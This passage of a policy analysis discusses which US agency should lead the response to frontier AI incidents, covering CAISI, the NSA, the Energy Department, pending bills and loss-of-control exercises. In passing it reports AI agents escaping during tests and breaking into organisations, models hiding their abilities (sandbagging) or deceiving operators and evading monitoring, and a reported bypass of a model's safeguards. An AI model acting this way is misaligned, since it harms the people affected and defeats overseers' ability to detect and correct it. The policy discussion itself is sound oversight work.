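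The researchers would probably have little legal protection even if their account is entirely right. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI whom Nolan quotes, points out that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government, to law enforcement or to people inside their own company. He knows of no law that protects disclosures to a private safety group, and he thinks there probably shouldn't be one. Companies do need to keep some secrets, even from well-meaning outsiders. But the federal government relies on private evaluators to find problems it doesn't look for itself, and the employees who know most about those problems take a risk if they speak to an evaluator in a way their employer dislikes.

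Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings show the danger of letting AI companies supervise themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers for a living and so is hardly neutral, but the argument doesn't depend on the researchers being right. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's comments about their dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety, which could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds to fire them. A colleague who now finds a model hiding its abilities may decide not to tell METR. Reporting it to CAISI would probably be safer under California law, but CAISI has no public procedure for taking employees' reports and no duty to act on them.

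## Who settles disputes between agencies, and proposals for a permanent lead

When two federal departments disagree about how to handle a frontier AI event, only the president can give both of them an order. Several White House offices try to settle such disputes before they reach him. As of early December 2026, Jay Clayton holds three of the relevant jobs: Director of National Intelligence, chair of the Super Intelligence Force and acting National Cyber Director. None of these jobs clearly lets him tell the FBI how to run an investigation or make CAISI test a model.

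### The White House offices

| Office | Who runs it | Basis | Part in an AI event |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Council | The president | Statute of 1947 | Its committees settle national security disputes |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Jay Clayton (acting) | Statute of 2021 | Plans the joint response to serious cyberattacks |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy | Michael Kratsios | Statute of 1976 | Advises on AI policy |
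| Chief of staff | Stephen Miller | The president's choice | Controls much of what reaches the president |
| Super Intelligence Force | Jay Clayton | The president's decision, October 2026 | Coordinates AI policy and owes him a report |

Congress gave the National Cyber Director broad responsibilities and few powers. The director advises the president on cybersecurity and leads planning for the government's joint response to serious cyberattacks. But the statute doesn't change other agencies' powers, and it doesn't let the director run criminal investigations or military operations. A director who has the president's confidence can still settle many disputes between agencies informally.

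The June 2026 executive order told the agencies designing the voluntary testing framework to consult the White House chief of staff through the National Cyber Director. Both posts have since changed hands. Susie Wiles was still chief of staff in early October, but *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026) identifies Stephen Miller as chief of staff by November 20. Miller had reportedly pushed to remove Sean Cairncross as cyber director, arguing that Cairncross lacked the credentials.

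Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, then served as acting national cyber director for a few days. President Trump decided to nominate her for the permanent job, and *Kirsten Davies to become national cyber director nominee* (Starks, 2026) explains that the acting director cannot also be the nominee. So Clayton took over until the Senate votes. *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) reports that Davies will advise Clayton in the meantime, and that he had already worked closely with the National Security Council and the NSA on AI.

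Clayton's new job weakens a check on the NSA. The NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director before deciding that a model is "covered". The National Cyber Director used to be someone from outside the intelligence agencies, but is now the official who oversees them. The NSA's director must still consult the science adviser and the director of CISA.

The arrangement may not last long. A senior official told Axios that Clayton intends to serve only until the Senate confirms Davies (Sabin, 2026, *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*). A former CISA official thought he could gain influence over cybersecurity decisions, which would concentrate more authority in the White House. CISA is rebuilding. It has about 400 candidates in hiring or clearance and plans to hire at least 600 more. It still has only an acting director, and several senators have blocked a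 quick vote on the nominee, Mike LoSapio of the software company Palantir.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the September order

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026. He tasked it with "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep the United States ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three members besides Clayton: Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) adds the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries, and David Sacks, the former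 White House AI adviser.

Neither list includes the attorney general or the secretaries of Commerce, Homeland Security or Energy. These officials oversee the FBI, CAISI, CISA and the national laboratories, which would do much of the work in an incident. The lists may be incomplete, and Clayton can presumably invite anyone he needs. Still, the group seems meant more for making policy than for running an emergency response.

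*Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) noted that Trump did not specify the force's powers when he announced it. The White House said in November that he had formally established it. None of the published accounts puts the force, or any agency, in charge of an incident. The force has nevertheless told developers to report incidents immediately, and a company might reasonably assume that a group answering to the president could make trouble for it.

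The force has 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to complete a report on AI's risks and opportunities. Ruberry writes that the report will also determine the federal government's responsibility, so it could recommend a lead agency or conclude that companies should mostly supervise themselves. Trump said in late September that the companies had already signed a voluntary pact to do roughly that.

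The White House's September 29 executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), seems to have changed less. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that it gave agencies the new term "super intelligence" (SI) and told the science adviser to draft a legal definition within 60 days, by November 28. As reported, the order does not assign anyone to lead in an incident. The definition could still matter, because an agency responsible for "SI incidents" would need to know which systems count. For example, a definition limited to the most advanced models might leave out an older model that a criminal had adapted for hacking.

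### CAISI's informal line to the White House

CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials cited in a November 8 Associated Press story on ABC News. The story does not name the office, and the center is still formally part of the Commerce Department. The Information had earlier reported that three senior officials would work under the science adviser and the National Cyber Director, so CAISI may now report partly to Clayton.

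Some critics worry the White House could politicize decisions about dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and officials might alter or mute the center's findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would be in charge. Others think working closer to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI.

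More influence for CAISI would have some value. A CAISI official working near the president's advisers might have been able to suggest testing the reported bypass before Commerce restricted Anthropic's models in June.

The informality of the move is harder to defend than the move itself. If the president transferred CAISI openly, Congress would know whom to question about a suppressed finding. As things stand, a White House official could ask for a softer conclusion, and the Commerce Department would still be accountable for it.

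### How agencies settle disputes now

Suppose the AI agent from the earlier example is still active inside the company that makes infusion pumps. The FBI wants to watch it for a day to learn which other companies it has entered. CISA wants the company to disconnect its servers immediately, and neither agency can overrule the other.

If the government has formed a Unified Coordination Group, the agencies would argue their positions there first. They could then take the dispute to the Cyber Response Group, the National Security Council's deputies committee, the cabinet secretaries on its principals committee, and finally the president. The company could also end the dispute at any point by disconnecting its own servers.

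Two other kinds of dispute have written rules. One is over whether the government should disclose a software flaw it has found or keep it secret for use in spying. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017, representatives of about ten departments and agencies try to agree and vote if they can't. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. This process would apply if the NSA used a frontier model to find a flaw in a bank's software.

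The other set of rules covers export licenses. Under an executive order that President Clinton signed in 1995, a department that disagrees with a licensing decision has five days to appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries. It can then appeal to a cabinet-level board, and after that to the president. These deadlines are useful because they stop a department from winning by delay. But the rules govern license applications, so they gave no other department a vote when Lutnick decided that Anthropic needed a license.

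No public procedure covers a disagreement between agencies about whether a model is dangerous. If CAISI warned that a model was deceiving its operators and the Pentagon wanted to keep using it, either could take the dispute to the National Security Council, the science adviser or the Super Intelligence Force. Each would have reason to choose the office most likely to agree with it.

### When agencies have claimed the same work

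The NSA and NIST have competed for authority over computer security since the 1980s. In 1984 President Reagan gave the NSA's director a leading role in protecting government computers, including some that held sensitive but unclassified information. Many in Congress did not want an intelligence agency setting rules for civilian systems. In the Computer Security Act of 1987, Congress gave that job to the standards bureau that soon became NIST, with the NSA as its technical adviser.

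The statute did not fully settle the matter. In 1989 NIST and the NSA set up a joint working group with equal numbers from each, and critics complained that this gave the NSA back much of its influence. The NSA had far more cryptographers, so NIST needed its help regardless of the law. If Congress made CAISI the lead for AI without giving it enough staff, the same thing would probably happen.

The Department of Homeland Security had a similar quarrel with the NSA. Rod Beckström resigned in March 2009 after about a year running the department's National Cybersecurity Center. He complained that the NSA dominated the department's cyber work and that his center had received too little money.

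In the clearest case in 2026, some officials complained that the June executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The Treasury's clearinghouse also overlaps with CISA's long-standing work on software flaws, and the Pentagon's planned reporting process may duplicate the one that NIST, the NSA and CISA set up. There is little public evidence that these agencies fought over the work, and CISA was so short-staffed that it may have welcomed the help.

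### A testing center established by Congress

On October 13, 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked Clayton and Kratsios for a coordinated national response to AI dangers. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* summarizes their letter. They wrote that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which models escaped, evaded monitoring or otherwise behaved unexpectedly. They asked for more money and expertise for CAISI, and for independent testing there and at the Energy Department's laboratories, which would strengthen several institutions without putting one in charge.

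Congress could go further and establish CAISI by statute. The center's current position is weak. The administration renamed it twice, hired and fired a director within days, and stopped it from publishing, all without a vote in Congress. A statute could give the director a fixed term and require the center to examine every serious warning and report regularly to Congress.

In July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have written the AI Safety Institute into law. The House science committee approved a similar bill that September. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended.

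The usual worry is that developers would stop cooperating if CAISI became a regulator. NIST has no tradition of regulating companies, and engineers share problems with it partly because it can't fine them. OpenAI quickly fixed the two flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, but its lawyers might have been slower to cooperate with an enforcement agency.

Congress could make CAISI responsible for receiving and assessing warnings without giving it the power to punish, and let another agency order a fix. A developer could still refuse to hand over a model unless the law also required access. Even so, an employee who discovered sabotage would know where to send the evidence, and members of Congress would know whom to question if nothing happened.

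### Putting the NSA or the Energy Department in charge

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would assign mandatory reviews to the NSA. The agency has hackers and secure computers, operates around the clock, and has experience giving binding orders to the owners of national security systems. It would be the best choice for understanding a new hacking model overnight.

Making the NSA the lead for every AI event would reopen the 1987 argument about an intelligence agency's authority over civilians. Supporters could reasonably answer that Congress might limit the NSA to cyber dangers and appoint an outside inspector to watch it, but the NSA would then lead on only one danger and leave biology and deception to someone else.

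The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the largest models to take part in a testing program at the Energy Department. On request, developers would have to give the department information about a model, potentially including its code, training data and weights. A developer that released a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

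The bill covers misalignment more directly than most federal documents do. Its list of dangers includes loss of control and "scheming behavior", in which a model deceives people by hiding its abilities (sandbagging) or undermining oversight. The Energy Department would have to look for sandbagging, which no agency is now required to investigate. The department already has many of the facilities it would need, because its laboratories assess nuclear weapons without test explosions.

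The department also has a reason to want AI to advance quickly. It runs the Genesis Mission and would be testing the products of companies it works with. The Atomic Energy Commission was in a similar position. It both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, largely because the two jobs conflicted. The Energy Department inherited much of the commission's promotional work.

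Congress could reduce the conflict by giving the testing to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which has its own leadership within the Energy Department and a culture built around preventing disasters. This would not remove the conflict, since the agency and the rest of the department would both still answer to the energy secretary. But it would probably be quicker than building laboratories elsewhere.

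### A different lead for each danger

Federal plans for radiation emergencies assign a lead agency according to where the material came from, so officials can usually work out who is in charge without calling the White House. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission leads if a licensed power plant leaks, while the Energy Department or the Pentagon leads if the material comes from a weapon in its custody. The Environmental Protection Agency can lead when nobody knows who owns the material.

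A plan for AI could give cyber findings to the NSA, nuclear findings to the Energy Department, and misalignment warnings to CAISI. Officials would have to choose a lead agency for biological findings, because at least five parts of the government have a claim to them. President Biden's 2024 memorandum assigned some of these roles, although it covered testing more fully than emergencies.

A single incident involving an AI agent can fall into several categories. For example, an agent might break into a company that makes DNA to order, alter a customer's request and erase the evidence. This would be a cyber incident, possibly a biological danger and certainly a warning of misalignment. If three agencies each waited for another to decide which part mattered most, dividing incidents by category would make the situation worse.

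A default lead would deal with most of this problem. For example, CISA could take charge of any active break-in, and the White House would have 24 hours to choose another agency. The official who settles a dispute should not also run one of the agencies in it. Clayton fails that test whenever the NSA or another intelligence agency is involved, so a permanent National Cyber Director or a deputy national security adviser would be a better choice.

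This plan fits the expertise the government already has, and the president could adopt most of it without a new law. Its main weakness is that a later president could cancel it just as easily.

### An accident board or a new agency

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes but does not regulate airlines. It can subpoena evidence, and it publishes its findings. Congress made it fully independent of the Transportation Department in the 1970s so it could criticize the government's safety rules. An AI board on this model could have chosen which months of OpenAI's logs to examine after the Hugging Face break-in, instead of accepting the company's choice.

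Congress also solved two problems for the NTSB that remain unsolved for AI. People suing over a crash cannot use the board's reports as evidence, which makes companies somewhat less afraid to speak candidly. And if the attorney general, after consulting the board's chair, decides that a crash may have been an intentional crime, the FBI takes priority in the investigation. A similar rule would have been useful in July 2026, when nobody yet knew whether a person had directed the AI agent that attacked Hugging Face.

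The government has tried a similar board for hacking, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and private experts that began work in 2022. Its 2024 report found that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into its email systems. But the board had no subpoena power and existed only by executive order. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were studying Chinese break-ins at telephone companies. An AI board would need a statute to protect its members from the same dismissal.

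Crash investigations often take a year or more, and developers replace their models much faster than airlines replace planes. The NTSB partly avoids this delay by issuing preliminary reports and urgent recommendations. An AI board could do the same, but someone else would still have to lead the response on the first day.

Others have proposed a new agency with power over the models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee in May 2023 that such an agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke licenses. In 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King offered three options for federal oversight: a coordinating body, an existing agency or a new one. A bill Romney and several colleagues introduced that December would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department.

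A new agency could have all the powers the present ones lack, including the power to delay a release to Americans, but it could take years to work well. The Department of Homeland Security opened in 2003 by combining 22 existing agencies, and government auditors put its reorganization on their list of high-risk programs the same year. Congress could shorten the wait by starting with CAISI's staff and agreements. A smaller agency would be quicker to build, but with a staff as small as CAISI's it would depend on the NSA and the laboratories for most difficult tests.

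### Two research proposals for handling an AI emergency

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) proposes a three-phase legal regime for AI incidents that threaten national security.

In the first phase, the law would define an incident, and a developer would have to write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system, arguing with evidence that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat. In the second phase, the developer would notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. In the third, the agency would help change the developer's security and safety procedures to make a repeat less likely. The proposal borrows from civilian nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens, where companies or laboratories already have to report certain failures.

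The reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026 is a good test of the idea. Under such a regime, Anthropic would have explained beforehand why its safeguards were adequate, so the government would have had a specific claim to check when another company said it had found a way around them. The third phase would also have directed attention to fixing the safeguards, which an export restriction on foreigners did not do.

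The regime would have helped less with the Hugging Face break-in, because it is designed for systems after deployment and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. Congress would need to extend it to testing and internal use, where several of the 2026 incidents began. Judging a national security case also takes expertise, so a weak agency might file it without evaluating it.

The other proposal starts with the government's own preparations. Wasil, Smith, Katzke and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, borrowed methods from counterterrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, fields in which officials prepare for threats without knowing exactly what will happen or when. They worked through three scenarios, asking whether the federal government could detect, prevent and respond to each:

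- a powerful AI system escapes human control
- a foreign actor steals the weights of a powerful model
- users get around the safeguards on a public model and use it to develop biological weapons

The study found gaps in federal preparedness and called for a better understanding of loss-of-control scenarios, better detection, and response plans made in advance. The government has made uneven progress since then. It understands loss of control better, mostly because AI agents from several companies broke into real organizations. The October 2026 key practices define loss-of-control incidents and describe how developers should prepare for them.

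Detection still depends mostly on what companies choose to report. The federal government helps protect model weights from theft only at companies that want the help, and the repeal of Biden's memorandum removed the public deadlines for classified testing of biological dangers.

Response plans have advanced least. CISA's AI playbook and the 2024 draft of the national cyber response plan both deal mainly with cybersecurity. The federal government has no public plan for a model that has escaped human control, so officials would have to decide during the emergency who leads. A secret plan may exist, but hospitals and AI developers could not rehearse it.

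### Exercises on loss of control

In 2025, RAND, a research organization that often advises the government, published an account of a tabletop exercise it had held about a "robot insurgency." Participants played members of the National Security Council's principals committee facing AI-driven cyberattacks. They had to consider responses without knowing whether a human enemy or an AI acting by itself was responsible.

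Attribution was the main difficulty. The government can threaten or sanction a hostile state and obtain warrants against a criminal, but these tools are not much use against software that nobody controls. The Hugging Face investigation faced a smaller version of this problem when many experts suspected a foreign government. An AI agent's logs may quickly show who or what was responsible, which is a good reason to decide in advance who will ask the developer for them.

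The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, runs exercises that cover a longer period. Each takes about four hours to play, and around a dozen people take the roles of governments, company leaders and the AI systems themselves. The group drew on about 25 earlier exercises when it wrote *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which companies automate AI research and may lose control of the results. Having someone play the AI systems is useful because the other players cannot assume that a model will follow instructions.

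*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of a similar game, *Intelligence Rising*. The game's facilitators found that racing between rival developers tended to destabilize the game and that cooperation between countries was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Those lessons concern strategy over years, so they are of little help in deciding which American agency should act during an incident.

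These games are better at revealing confusion than at predicting events. The organizers write the scenario and decide what happens after each move, and players who know the subject is loss of control will expect to lose control. The games also cannot show how often real models would behave as the scenario describes.

Exercises that reveal confusion about agency roles can still be useful if someone resolves it. In 2019 the Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, a series of influenza pandemic exercises in which participants were unsure which federal agencies were responsible for what. When COVID-19 arrived a few months later, the government put the department in charge, then moved the lead to the Federal Emergency Management Agency in March 2020.

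A useful AI exercise would include the FBI, CISA, the NSA, CAISI, the Energy Department and at least one developer. The scenario could involve an AI agent that is still running, a developer that wants to keep its logs private and two agencies that both think they are in charge. If the participants could not name a lead within an hour, the White House would know that its plan needed a clearer way to choose one. CISA's two exercises in 2024 show that companies will take part, although those exercises focused on cybersecurity.

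### Bills in the new Congress

| Bill | Who would lead | What it would change | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (2024) | The AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | Give the institute a basis in law | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Romney's bill of December 2024 | A new office in the Commerce Department | Create federal oversight of the most capable models | Lapsed in January 2025 |
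| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Energy Department | Require testing before release | Not law; lapses in January 2027 unless enacted |
| Secure AI Development Act (2026) | NSA | Make government review mandatory | Not law; lapses in January 2027 unless enacted |

Any bill the present Congress has not passed expires when it ends on January 3, 2027, but sponsors can reintroduce their bills the same month. Democrats won both chambers in November, which puts Cantwell in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, so a bill for a civilian lead and a bill for the NSA could both have powerful sponsors in the same party.

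A statute for CAISI looks easier to pass than mandatory testing. Both parties have supported the center, it costs little, and OpenAI has asked for more funding for it. Mandatory testing also has Republican support, including Hawley's, but President Trump has repeatedly said he prefers voluntary measures. He could veto a testing bill, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him.

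Sponsors may try to attach a proposal to the annual defense bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto. Congress created the National Cyber Director through a defense bill that became law over Trump's veto. The Super Intelligence Force's report is due about four weeks after the new Congress meets, so some members may wait to see whether the administration chooses a lead agency itself.
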